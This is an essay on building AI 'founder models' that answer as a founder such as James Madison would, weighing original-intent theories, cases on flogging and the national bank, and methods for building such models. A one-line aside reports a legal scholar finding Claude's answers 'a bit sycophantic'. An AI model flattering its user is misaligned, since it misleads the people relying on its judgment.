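# Simulating a founder's judgment with AI to settle questions of original intent

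## The proposal to ask a simulated founder

A founder model is an AI system built to answer questions as a particular founder would have answered them. The founder is the person or group whose directives an institution still treats as binding, such as the drafters of a constitution, the leader who set up a regime, or the creator of a company or trust. Founders' rules stay in force after they die, and their successors argue about what the founders would have wanted in cases the rules do not clearly cover. Some writers now propose that AI could answer that question, and several people have already built crude founder models.

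The First Amendment to the United States Constitution, in force since 1791, forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18, and the games industry sued. At the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument in *Schwarzenegger v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2010), Justice Antonin Scalia pressed the state's lawyer, Zackery Morazzini, on whether anyone in the founding period had thought that freedom of speech excluded portrayals of violence. Justice Samuel Alito joked that Scalia wanted to know "what James Madison thought about video games". Scalia replied that he wanted to know what Madison, who drafted the amendment, thought about violence. Morazzini then guessed in his client's favor, saying he knew of no evidence that the Founding Fathers meant to guarantee any right to video game retailers.

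The justices also disagreed about the founding generation in *Brown, et al. v. Entertainment Merchants Assn. et al* (2011), which is free to read on Justia. Scalia, writing for five justices, found no American tradition of specially restricting children's access to depictions of violence, and the Court struck down the law. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, citing Puritan family law, the colonists' reading of Locke and Rousseau, and letters in which Thomas Jefferson told his daughter Martha how to dress and when to practise music. He concluded that the founders' generation gave parents absolute authority over their children and could not have understood free speech to include a right to speak to children without going through their parents. Both men were originalists, judges who hold that a constitutional text keeps its original meaning, but they reached opposite conclusions from the same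 historical record.

### The argument in *AGI and Lock-in*

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) treat a version of Alito's joking question as an engineering problem. They examine how long an institution could hold to fixed values in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Lock-in is a state in which an important feature of society has become very unlikely to change. To lock in its founders' values, an institution first has to store them in enough detail to handle new cases. The goals they list as storable include always doing what some particular group of humans would have wanted.

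The argument starts from writing, which gave civilisation a longer memory. The people who wrote the Bible therefore influence the present more than people who lived before there were books. But writing carries little information compared with a mind. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the dilemmas that new technology brings, because "they simply didn't record enough details of their views." AGI could change this by letting people store values in minds. If scientists learn to emulate human brains, an institution could keep its founders' minds and question them at any level of detail. If they do not, it could instead keep artificial minds that had spent a long time with its first stakeholders, discussing how to interpret its principles in a wide variety of edge cases. These minds could also store a huge amount of data about the stakeholders and later use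 it to predict what they would have thought about something new.

The three authors claim that this is feasible once AGI exists, not that it is likely. They consider the preservation of information one of the more solid parts of their case. This is most convincing for copying, since digital error correction can keep a file intact for an extremely long time. But copying a thin record perfectly does not add to it, and they do not estimate how much data would be enough to predict a person's judgment on a new question. Their argument works best for founders who are alive or not yet born and can arrange to leave extensive records. For founders who are already dead, the Bible example counts against the idea. A defender could reply that Madison left far more than the Bible's authors did, and that a useful prediction does not need a whole mind. Only a test on real decisions can show whether that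 is right.

### Emulated, taught and posthumous founders

The proposal covers three different machines. The most ambitious is a brain emulation, a computer model of how one particular brain works. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from a simulation, which matches the outputs of the thing it copies, because an emulation matches them by reproducing the same internal causes.

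One example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It will reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, because those are in the text. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing. A diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it, so a great many possible minds are consistent with the same pages.

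Nobody can emulate a person today, or anything close. The largest piece of human brain that scientists have mapped down to the connections between its cells is about one cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the whole. People have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The complete maps are of small animals. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*, present one of the newest, which covers a male fly's brain and central nervous system. Within days, people online had a virtual fly playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how these demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber player, for example, had overtrained on a single track and made little use of the fly's vision.

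Mapping a brain also requires fixing it chemically after death and slicing it, and emulating it requires recordings made while it was alive. This rules out emulating Madison or any other founder who is already dead.

In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) attached the wiring diagram of a worm to a simulated fly's body and trained a network by trial and error to connect the two. The creature walked very much like a real fly, but its makers call it biologically meaningless. Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that a model works the way the original does, so fine eighteenth-century prose from any kind of founder model is weak evidence that it reproduces the founder's judgment.

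A taught model learns from a founder who can still correct it. Nobody has yet built the AGI that Finnveden and his co-authors describe, which would patiently learn from its founder, but a simple version of the idea exists in Digital Ray, a chatbot of Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. According to Oninvest's *'Digital Ray'*, Dalio's team trained it on 40 years of his material, including written decision principles and his answers to questions. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Dalio rated it about 95% as good as talking to him, and 80% on markets and economics. A month later, a Fortune (2025) journalist spent an hour with the bot and found its view of a possible AI bubble broadly similar to Dalio's, but its view of the national debt considerably more optimistic, even though Dalio has written books about debt crises. The journalist could spot this error because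 the real Dalio was available for comparison.

A posthumous model has no such help. It is built after the founder's death from the surviving record of what the founder wrote, said and decided. This is the only kind that could be used to ask what Madison would have thought of video games, and the only kind available to most old institutions. Such models are also cheap, and people are already making them. Panasonic has a model of its founder. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) reports on a Harvard panel that included Stacey Wales, whose family made an AI-generated courtroom statement depicting her late brother.

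### How a language model answers for a dead person

Posthumous models run on language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, written P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) for a text x₁, …, xₙ. A token is a word or part of a word. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the program on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that came next in the writing gets a higher probability.

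After the words "Congress shall make no law respecting an establishment of", such a model will assign nearly all the probability to "religion", because the sentence is famous and appears many times in the training text. If the model is instead asked a question about semi-automatic rifles and told to answer as James Madison, no true continuation exists. Its probabilities have to come from whatever training text resembles the situation, including Madison's letters but also modern textbooks about him, court opinions, newspaper columns on gun control and historical novels. The companies behind chatbots then train them further to give helpful and polite replies, which also affects the answer.

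Builders have three main ways to push these probabilities toward a founder, and they often combine them.

*Prompting* means writing instructions into the text that the model continues, without changing its parameters. The journalist A.J. Jacobs, in an essay for TIME from his 2024 book *The Year of Living Constitutionally*, told ChatGPT to answer as Madison and asked whether the Second Amendment protects AR-15 rifles. He got seven paragraphs of benefits and drawbacks. When he demanded a yes or no, he got "No". He also asked about the 2018 case of a Christian baker who refused to make a cake for a gay wedding, and the simulated Madison sided with the baker. Jacobs called ChatGPT his best chance of talking with Madison, because it had taken in everything Madison wrote. He also noted that a few weeks earlier it had told him he had a daughter called Tibby, who does not exist.

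Prompts can be much more elaborate than that. For *Founding fathers on today's America* (2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had OpenAI's o1-pro model draft an outline and then write a treatise chapter by chapter. The system in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) predicts what a named justice would say next at oral argument. Its prompt has the model choose one action at a time and limits the number of steps before it must make a final prediction. One of the printed examples is for Clarence Thomas, who is alive and on the bench, so researchers can check predictions against his real questions.

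*Retrieval* adds a search of the record for passages that bear on the question and puts them into the prompt, so the model has the founder's own words when it composes the answer. A reader can then check whether the passages support the answer. Where the founder wrote nothing on the point, the search returns the closest passages it finds, and the model has to infer the rest. A single family can now give a dead relative's papers to a general model. Crosby's column *Afraid of the Big Bad AI?* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal story with some horror, describes a son who loaded 17,500 pages from his late father's filing cabinets into Anthropic's Claude and used old voicemails to reproduce the father's voice.

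*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen body of text, which changes the model's parameters. *The Foundry Project* fine-tuned Qwen 3-32B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to write and reason like Madison. Its builders first condensed 468,000 words of primary sources and 1.8 million words of scholarly biography into a 5,000-word character document written in the first person. They report a score of 8.97 out of 10 on their own set of 36 prompts. The biographies contained nearly four times as many words as the primary sources, so the model was trained largely on a scholarly consensus about Madison, presented in his voice. All of this source material is also tiny compared with the text Qwen had already learned from, most of which was written long after Madison died.

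None of these methods gives stable answers. Coan and Surden (2025), in a law review article on AI and constitutional interpretation, list technical limits that include sensitivity to training and architecture, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, and randomness. In June 2026, *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) described high-performing, reliably steerable models of past periods as just out of reach, though probably only months away. A better model of a period may still not be a model of a person. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, sets an easier target than a founder because it asks for a type of writer, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, rather than a named individual. Even there, the researchers doubt that a model of texts is a model of the minds behind them. They also note that a student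 who asks a model to speak for the past has no easy way to tell an accurate answer from a caricature.

### Who wants one, and who is afraid of it

Regimes and companies want continuity, but when a leader dies, the next one may see things differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so the size of the effect is in dispute. Dalio had the same worry about Bridgewater. Nine years before Digital Ray, Fortune (2016) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that succession was a major motive for the firm's Principles Operating System, a project to put his worldview into code.

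A court might also want a founder model because lawyers who guess at the founders' wishes tend to guess in their client's favour, as Morazzini did, and a model that neither side controlled could act as a check on them. The model would also be fast. When Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked Morazzini for the earliest statute of the kind he was relying on, he did not know, and thought it might date from the early 1900s, "perhaps later". A decent search of the historical record could have quickly settled that. *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Calvert, 2024) reports that John Bush, a federal appeals judge, thinks AI may eventually help judges find the original public meaning of constitutional text. That is a much more modest task than a founder model's. Finding out what people wrote about violence in 1791 is research, and the speed of that research is no argument for asking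 a simulated Madison to rule on a video game.

The first fear is that a simulated founder could go on issuing rulings after his death. People who live under a bad founder have usually been able to count on his dying and on his heirs quietly reinterpreting his rules, and a simulation would take that away. Finnveden et al. warn that very stable institutions could threaten humanity's whole future if their values were poorly chosen and inflexible, though they add that some stability may be necessary to preserve liberal democracy.

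The other fear is that a simulation would give a guess Madison's authority. Everyone in the courtroom knew that Morazzini was a lawyer with a client and could discount his guess accordingly. The same guess is harder to discount when it comes in Madison's voice from a machine that seems to have no client. But somebody picked the documents, wrote the prompt and chose the base model, and Madison cannot object to those choices.

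Jacobs's "No" on the AR-15 shows how hard it is to trace an answer to its source. Madison's writing about militias may have influenced it, as may the modern gun debate in the training text, the way OpenAI trained its chatbot to respond, or the demand for a single word after seven paragraphs of weighing. Nobody can tell which from the answer. A court or board that receives a ruling from a founder model therefore has to ask whether it came from the founder and, if not, who supplied it.

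## Choosing which kind of original intent to ask about

"What did the founder intend?" can mean at least four different questions, and whoever builds a founder model has to choose among them. A language model will answer any of them fluently, and a reader usually cannot tell from the answer which question it addresses. The choice changes what anyone would have to find out about the founder. When Justice Alito joked that Justice Scalia wanted to know what James Madison thought about video games, Scalia replied that he wanted to know what Madison thought about violence. Madison had no opinion of video games, but he may well have had one about violence in books and plays, and a historian could look for it.

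The founder's *intended meaning* is what they wanted the words to convey. Their *expected applications* are the ways they thought the directive would apply to cases known at the time. Their *purpose* is what they wanted the directive to achieve. Their *counterfactual judgment* is what they would have decided about a case they never considered. The founder once had the first three in mind but never made the counterfactual judgment, so a model that supplies one is always adding something, however well it does so. All four differ from *original public meaning*, which is what the words conveyed to ordinary informed readers when the directive took effect, and for which the founder's private thoughts are at most evidence.

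### Flogging and the Eighth Amendment

The Eighth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". Suppose a state legislature today brings back flogging for thieves.

The expected application is fairly clear, since most members of the House of Representatives evidently thought flogging would remain legal. *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), a U.S. Supreme Court death penalty case, reprints their short debate. William Smith of South Carolina objected that the words were too indefinite. Samuel Livermore of New Hampshire said that villains often deserve whipping, "and perhaps having their ears cut off", and asked whether the clause would put a stop to that. The House approved the clause anyway, and in 1790 the same Congress passed a criminal law that punished theft with up to 39 lashes. However, Livermore's worry makes sense only if the words could cover more than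 his colleagues expected.

Intended meaning is harder, and much of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's disagreement with Scalia was about it. According to The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts*, Dworkin accepted "semantic originalism", which starts from what lawmakers intended to say, and rejected "expectation originalism", which reads a text as having the results they expected. If Congress meant to ban punishments that really are cruel, its members could have been wrong about whipping, just as a man who promises to treat his children fairly can be wrong about what fairness requires. On that reading, the amendment may well forbid the flogging bill.

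Scalia also claimed to follow what the text said, and he did not confine it to what people knew in 1791. Pomona College's *Dworkin vs. Scalia* (2020), a set of philosophy course notes, records that he thought the amendment ruled out torture with cattle prods, bright lights and recorded music, but found it obvious that the Constitution permits the death penalty. According to the notes, Dworkin argued that Scalia needs either expectation originalism or a meaning that is "dated and concrete", roughly "what people in 1791 considered cruel", which would leave flogging lawful. Both men say they want to know what the drafters meant to say, but a debate in which one congressman called the words too indefinite will not settle which of them is right.

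Chatbots can describe this problem. In Dorf on Law's *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude*, the constitutional scholar Michael Dorf prints a January 2026 conversation with Anthropic's Claude. One reply raised the question of whether the framers' acceptance of flogging was part of what they meant by the words or a failure to apply their own principle. Dorf found the answers useful, if a bit sycophantic. But if a user told Claude to answer yes or no as a member of the First Congress, its answer would have to assume one side of that question, and the user would not see the assumption.

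Asking about the clause's purpose doesn't settle the question either, because the answer depends on which purpose the builder chooses. Livermore thought the clause expressed "a great deal of humanity". If its aim was humane punishment, the flogging bill probably violates it. But if the aim was to keep a new and distrusted national government from inventing tortures, the bill is allowed, because flogging was an old and familiar punishment.

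A simulation can also be asked for a counterfactual judgment, such as how Livermore would have voted on the flogging bill had he seen modern prisons. He told the House that if someone invented a more lenient way of correcting vice and deterring others, the legislature would be prudent to adopt it, so he might have voted against the bill. He would probably still have said that the Constitution leaves the decision to legislators, since his objection to the clause was that it might restrict them. "What would Livermore have wanted?" and "How would Livermore have ruled?" can therefore get opposite answers from the same evidence.

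The legal scholar John Stinneford argues in *Death, Desuetude, and Original Meaning* that the original public meaning of "cruel and unusual" was cruel and contrary to long usage. He is responding to the common complaint that originalism would allow flogging and branding. Usage kept developing after 1791, so a punishment that the states abandoned generations ago can become contrary to it. Flogging could then be unconstitutional now under the original meaning, though hardly anyone in 1791 expected that.

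This last inquiry doesn't depend on what any founder thought, so Judge Bush's proposal suits it much better than a founder model does. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence could make originalist analysis easier, federal appeals judge says* reports that he wants AI to review a large database of historical writing, including personal letters, and give something like an expert opinion on how the public understood a phrase. A simulated Madison would substitute one man's usage, or a guess at it, for the public's.

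### Whether a text means what its author meant

Larry Alexander, a law professor, thinks an interpreter can only be looking for the intended meaning, a position he calls unfashionable and ridiculed. In *Telepathic Law*, he argues that a text is a code, made of marks that somebody chose to convey an idea to an audience. The marks alone don't show which code they belong to, so a reader who ignores the author has no particular reason even to read them as English. In *Simple-Minded Originalism* (2008), he adds that a constitution is no different from a shopping list in this respect. If a wife writes "chips", the husband in the shop wants to know whether she meant crisps or french fries, and a survey of other shoppers would only help him guess.

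Lawrence Solum, another law professor, thinks this is wrong. In *Simple-Minded Originalism?*, Solum (2018) identifies the claim that a text necessarily means what its author intended as one of the two propositions at the core of Alexander's position. The shopping list seems a poor comparison in one way, because only the husband has to obey it and he can phone home, while millions of strangers have to obey a constitution and can read its words but not its drafter's thoughts.

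Drafters' intent and textual meaning can produce opposite results in a case. Law & Liberty's *Why Originalism?* gives the Slaughterhouse Cases of 1873 as an example. White butchers in Louisiana invoked the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects the privileges and immunities of citizens. The Supreme Court ruled against them, partly because it found that their claim did not fit the "spirit" of the amendment, which was adopted after the Civil War.

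Alexander's argument supports founder models less than it first appears to. Alexander (1996) claims in *Originalism, or Who Is Fred?* that many apparent rivals to his view still look for an author's intention, but replace the real authors with hypothetical ones or with other real authors. A founder model does the same whenever it goes beyond the historical record, because it then gives the intention of a hypothetical Madison constructed by someone else. Anyone persuaded by Alexander has a reason to ask what Madison meant in 1789, but no reason to defer to what a simulation of him prefers today.

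In *The Original Understanding of Original Intent* (1985), H. Jefferson Powell concluded that the framers themselves did not think the modern appeal to their intent was appropriate. Part of his evidence, quoted in Farber's *The Originalism Debate* (1989), is that a late eighteenth-century lawyer understood the "intent" of a legal document as the reasonable and legal meaning of its words, and that English judges did not search legislative history for it. The historian Charles Lofgren accepted this account of legal method but argued that Americans turned to the ratifiers' intent earlier than Powell thought, at ratification or soon after. How far Madison himself wanted interpreters to consult the framers is a separate question, which affects how much weight to give a simulated answer.

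This causes a problem for builders. A model that has learned from eighteenth-century legal writing will often have seen "the intention of the act" used to refer to the legal meaning of the act's words. If a judge asks it for the drafters' intention, it may give a textual reading in period language, which the judge will then mistake for an account of what the drafters were thinking.

### Imaginative reconstruction and translation

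Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, treated counterfactual judgment as part of ordinary judging. *Statutory Pragmatism and Constitutional Structure* (Manning, 2007) describes his approach, which he called "imaginative reconstruction". On this view, Congress is busy and makes mistakes, so the words of a statute do not always express its purposes. The judge should therefore imagine himself in the place of the legislators who passed the statute and work out what they would have wanted in the circumstances of the case.

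A founder model performs imaginative reconstruction, so it inherits the method's main difficulty. The judge has to keep the legislators' values fixed while updating their knowledge, and it is often unclear what counts as a value and what counts as knowledge. Livermore would need to learn that prisons exist, but it is less clear whether he should also learn that most people now find whipping degrading. Learning this might lead him simply to agree with them, but without it he would be judging a society he does not understand. Manning contrasts Posner's earlier style with his later, more openly pragmatic one, which had the advantage that readers knew whose judgment they were getting.

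*Fidelity in Translation* (Lessig, 1993) offers a different way to apply a text in new circumstances. It compares the interpreter to a translator, who has to change the words to keep the meaning. When the setting of a constitutional clause has changed enough, the old reading no longer has its old effect, and a faithful interpreter needs a new reading to restore it. Lessig examines ten readings that changed without a change in the text, and argues that fidelity can explain them. He also takes limits on the interpreter from literary translation, where the translator may not improve the book.

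This method relies less on the founder than Posner's does, because nobody has to imagine how a dead man would react. The interpreter has to know what the clause did in its original setting, what has changed since, and which reading would do the same thing now. The hard part is deciding what counts as a change. Anyone can check that telephones exist, but a shift in what lawyers find reasonable is partly a shift in political opinion, and a translation that adjusts for it attributes the new opinion to the founder.

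### How broadly to state an intention

The best-known example of the level-of-generality problem involves wiretapping. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Laurence Tribe, in his foreword to the American Constitution Society's *It Is a Constitution We Are Expounding* (2009), recalls that the Supreme Court once held that it did not apply to wiretapping at all, because listening in involved no trespass on anybody's property. The Court changed its mind in 1967. Its earlier reading was right if the drafters intended to stop officers from breaking into houses and taking papers, but wrong if they intended to stop the government from prying into private life without good reason. Both descriptions of the drafters' intention are true, and if a historian found another hundred letters complaining about customs officers, they would probably fit both.

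Paul Brest, the law professor who coined the word "originalism" in 1980, sorted intentionalists partly by how broadly they read the adopters' intent. *Constitutional Interpretation and Original Meaning* (Lyons, 1986) quotes his definitions. A strict intentionalist decides a case as the adopters themselves would have, while a moderate one follows their intent only in fairly general terms, close to what people call the provision's purpose. Brest used the distinction to argue against the strict version. He thought the moderate version was hard to distinguish from what non-originalist judges already do, differing mostly in attitude toward the sources. Lyons objects that Brest's wording suggests intentions are specific and only purposes are general, when a person can also intend a general principle. That seems right, and it makes the builder's task harder, because calling something an "intention"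 doesn't settle how broad it is.

The level of generality at which a right is defined can decide a case before anyone looks at the evidence. Tribe and Dorf (1990), in *Levels of Generality in the Definition of Rights*, study how courts determine whether a liberty is "fundamental", which means the state needs a compelling justification to limit it. A judge will find little support in the American tradition for a right to use a certain drug, but a good deal for a right to control one's own body.

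The person who questions a founder model sets the level of generality, often without noticing. "May a constable fix a wire to a pole outside a man's house?" and "May the government listen to private conversations?" invite different answers. Some of the sensitivity to wording that Coan and Surden describe is instability, which averaging over many wordings would reduce. But when two wordings ask about intention at different levels, each answer may be right for its own question, so averaging them would not answer either question.

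### Groups with no single intention

Most constitutions have many authors. Brest's other complaint against the intentionalists was that the many framers and ratifiers often disagreed, so someone has to combine their intentions. Farber notes that some may have voted for a whole package, such as the Bill of Rights, without any view on parts of it. But he also thinks a common culture should have produced some agreement about what the words meant.

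Defenders of group intent fall roughly into two camps. One looks for an intention that all the legislators share, such as making law for the common good. *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent* (2024) argues instead that a provision means what a significant enough proportion of individual legislators intended it to mean. A builder could in principle compute this, but someone has to set the proportion, and counting individual intentions can also go wrong in a more basic way.

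Suppose 90 legislators vote to ban cruel and unusual punishments at a time when whipping is common. They all accept that the ban covers whipping only if whipping is cruel and a common punishment can still count as unusual. Thirty of them believe both things, thirty believe only that whipping is cruel, and thirty believe only that a common punishment can be unusual. So 60 legislators hold each belief, but only 30 think they have banned whipping. A model that represents every legislator accurately will therefore strike down a bill allowing whipping if it applies the majority's principles, but uphold the bill if it follows the result the majority expected.

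A model told to answer as "the founding fathers", as in Karpathy's o1-pro treatise, hides this step. Who belongs to the group is also debatable. Powell and Lofgren both hold that the debates of the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 had no authority as a source of meaning, because the Constitution took its force from the people who ratified it. Farber compares the drafters to congressional staff who write a bill for others to pass. The drafters also kept their proceedings secret from the ratifiers. A model of the drafters may therefore represent the wrong people.

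### Madison and the bank

The fight over a national bank shows both the group problem and the problem of dates. In February 1791, when the bill to charter the Bank of the United States was close to passing, Madison argued in his *Speech in Congress Opposing the National Bank* that the Constitution gave Congress no power to charter it. He recalled that the Convention had considered and rejected a power to grant charters of incorporation. He said the bill fell under neither the taxing nor the borrowing power, since it laid no tax and did "not borrow a shilling". The power to pass "necessary and proper" laws, he argued, covered direct means to a listed end. It could not support a chain in which borrowing implies accumulating capital, capital implies a bank, and a bank implies a monopoly. He said that in disputed cases the meaning of the parties to the instrument was a proper guide, and he read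 aloud from the state ratifying debates as evidence of that meaning.

Other founders found this somewhat amusing. According to Financial History (2015), Elias Boudinot of New Jersey answered by reading from Madison's own *Federalist* 44, one of the essays written to win ratification, which held that "whenever the end is required, the means are authorized". The House passed the bill by almost two to one. President Washington then asked his cabinet for advice. Jefferson's *Opinion on the Constitutionality of the Bill for Establishing a National Bank* (1791) concluded that neither the Constitution's specific powers nor its general phrases covered the bank. Eight days later, Hamilton's *Opinion on the Constitutionality of an Act to Establish a Bank* (1791) reached the opposite conclusion, and Washington signed the bill. Hamilton and Madison had both sat in the Convention and written most of the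 *Federalist* together. Jefferson, who had been in Paris while the Convention met, sided with Madison.

The charter ran out in 1811. In January 1815 Madison, by then president, vetoed a bill for a new bank. His *Veto Message on the National Bank* set aside the constitutional question as "precluded in my judgment by repeated recognitions" of such a bank by all three branches of government, and by signs that the nation agreed. He objected on practical grounds, for example that the proposed bank could not keep its notes in circulation during the war with Britain. In April 1816 he signed a charter for the second Bank of the United States.

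He explained himself in 1831, in a letter published as *Mr. Madison to Mr. Ingersoll*. The signed bill, he wrote, was "on the original question held to be unconstitutional". He signed it because the first bank had operated for twenty years, with yearly recognition from Congress and the acquiescence of local authorities and of the nation at large. A construction that successive legislatures of different parties had sustained should, in his view, overrule an individual's opinion, including a president's. (He misdates the signing to 1817.)

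Madison wrote the letter at eighty to defend himself against a charge of inconsistency, so it deserves some suspicion. His veto message supports the letter's account, since he gave the same reason there more than a year before he signed the bank bill. The need for money may still have helped persuade him. He calls the bank expedient and almost necessary in the letter, and no document can show how persuasive he would have found the precedents if the Treasury had not been short of money.

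So by his own account, Madison read the Constitution the same way in 1831 as in 1791, but his ruling on the bank went from no to yes. A model asked "Is a national bank constitutional?" could answer either way and quote him accurately. He had not simply become more permissive, because on March 3, 1817, his last full day in office, he vetoed a bill to fund roads and canals, writing that he could not reconcile it with the Constitution. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for a narrow reading of federal power, reprints the veto message, including his refusal to rely on "insufficient precedents", and complains that anyone who held his position on federal roads today would be taken for a lunatic. An advocate of broad federal power could just as easily cite his approval of the bank in 1816.

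If a model faithfully applied the rule about settled practice that Madison followed in 1816, its answer to many modern disputes would be whatever Congress and the courts have long accepted, which people can look up without a simulation. Institutions with a single founder also face the question of which period of the founder's views to use. Digital Ray draws on 40 years of Dalio's material, and unless its builders decide whether his earlier or later views prevail when they conflict, the choice will in effect be left to the software.

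### What to fix before building

An institution that wants a founder model should settle these points in writing before anyone trains it, and publish them with every answer:

1. Who the founder is. For a group, this means naming the members and saying how the model will treat their disagreements.
2. The date at which the model should represent the founder, and whether later changes of mind count.
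3. Which question the model answers: intended meaning, expected application, purpose or counterfactual judgment. If the institution wants original public meaning, it should commission research into historical usage instead.
4. How broadly to state the intention. The institution should also run each case one level narrower and one level broader, and report whether the result changes.
5. What the simulated founder knows about events after that date, including how later officials and courts have applied the directive.
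6. Whether the model gives the founder's private opinion, their vote as a legislator, or their ruling as an official bound by precedent.

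## Assembling the founder's record and building the model

Once an institution has decided which founder to consult and what to ask, it must gather the founder's record. Most of that record shows little about how the founder judged cases, and a builder who gives a model all of it at once gives a dinner invitation the same weight as a veto message.

### What each kind of evidence shows

A decision with written reasons is the best evidence, because it shows what the founder chose when the choice had consequences. Madison, for example, recommended roads and canals to Congress in his annual messages, but in 1817 he vetoed a bill for them and pointed Congress to the amendment process instead. From the veto message, a builder learns what Madison decided, his argument for it, and that he put a limit on power above a policy he liked, which a letter praising canals would not have shown.

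Drafts come next, since they can show which options the founder considered and dropped, but the builder has to find out who removed each one. Madison's 1789 draft of what became the Second Amendment excused people with religious scruples from military service. The Senate took that clause out, so we can't infer Madison's view from its absence in the final text.

Private letters are usually franker than public statements. In September 1787 Madison told Jefferson that he expected the new Constitution to fall short of its national purpose, and within three months he was defending it in the *Federalist*. But a letter commits its writer to little, and people often tell friends opinions they would never try to enforce.

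Speeches and published essays have firm dates and careful arguments. They show what the founder was prepared to defend in public, but he also shaped them to persuade a particular audience, so the *Federalist* is weaker evidence of Madison's own views than its fame suggests. Other people's recollections are the least reliable source because they depend on memory, and were often recorded decades later, during a quarrel over the founder's legacy. A builder may still need them for a founder who ruled mostly through conversation.

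This order suits a model built to predict rulings. If the institution instead wants to know what a text was meant to say, drafts and letters from the months when the text was being written should rank first.

### How a record misleads

Founders often sign words that other people wrote. In 1789 Madison helped to write George Washington's first inaugural address, then wrote both the House of Representatives' reply and Washington's answer to it. A builder who fine-tuned a model on Washington's collected papers would be teaching it some of Madison's reasoning under Washington's name. Because Washington adopted the words, they are evidence of what he would endorse, but poor evidence of how he would have reasoned about a new case. Authorship can also be disputed. Hamilton and Madison both claimed the same twelve *Federalist* essays, all of which had appeared under the pen name Publius.

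Founders also change their minds, as Madison did in practice on the bank, and a model trained on undated texts will blend early views with late ones. Some founders revise their own records too. Madison kept altering his notes of the Philadelphia Convention long after it ended, so a line dated 1787 may be one he wrote much later.

The surviving papers are not a fair sample of those that existed. Martha Washington burned nearly all of her correspondence with her husband, and a founder is likely to be least guarded in letters like those. Successors also sometimes edit an archive deliberately.

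The biggest gap in a founder's record is that it covers only a tiny fraction of the questions that could come up. A language model will answer the others just as fluently. One remedy is to accept "the record does not show" as an answer and check that the model gives it when it should. The benchmark *Chronologic* includes 62 questions of this type. One asks a model to explain, from the standpoint of a 1924 radio handbook, the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna. These antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so the right answer is "insufficient information". A founder's record also needs entries saying that somebody searched for a subject and found nothing.

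### From papers to dated entries

A record becomes much more useful when the builder breaks it into entries that each cover one decision. For every document, the builder confirms the date and author, then writes down what the founder knew at the time, the question they faced, what they ruled, and the reasons they gave. Madison's veto would look something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and document | March 3, 1817, veto message to the House |
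| Author and audience | Madison as president, writing to Congress and in public |
| Facts | Congress had voted to spend the government's income from the national bank on roads and canals, which Madison had himself recommended |
| Question | Does the Constitution let Congress build roads and canals? |
| Ruling | No |
| Reasons | The Constitution lists no such power. The power over commerce between states does not include it. Treating "general welfare" as a grant of power would leave Congress without limits |

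The question is the field in each entry that takes the most judgment to write. "May Congress build roads?" is much narrower than "May Congress spend money on whatever would benefit the country?", and Madison's reasons support answering no to both. Whoever writes the question chooses the level of generality for every later answer that draws on the entry. Keeping the ruling in a separate field lets a tester hide it and see whether the model arrives at it.

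Dates can be wrong, even in library catalogues. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly scans from the Internet Archive. Thirteen of the files came from the archive's lending collections, which hold modern books still in copyright, and the catalogue's date field had flagged none of them. Scanning software had also misread the year 1289 in an old encyclopedia as 1989. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that their supposedly pre-1913 model could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the U.S. Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both facts to serials that the library had dated by the year the series began. One founder's papers are few enough for people to check the dates by hand, and they should do so. They should also remove the introductions and footnotes that modern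 editors have added.

### Prompting, retrieval and written profiles

Prompting is the cheapest method because the builder pays only for the text that goes into and comes out of a general model. The builder tells the model who the founder is, what the date is, what kind of question it will answer, and what the simulated founder is supposed to know, and may add sample passages.

The typical failure is to build a modern chatbot that only imitates the founder's style. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (Res Obscura), the historian Benjamin Breen calls "Chat with Abraham Lincoln" a ruse. He writes that such a model will add some nineteenth-century diction, but "underneath the top hat it remains a 2026 chatbot". He thinks that asking it about Lincoln's depression or his private reasoning on emancipation produces historical fiction, because a language model has no special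 access to the inner life of the people whose words it was trained on.

In retrieval, a search program finds entries that fit the question. It usually converts each text, including the question, into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then copies into the prompt the few entries whose lists are closest to the question's. The builder tells the model to base its answer on those entries, cite them, and decline to answer if they aren't relevant. Most of the cost is the labour of preparing the entries.

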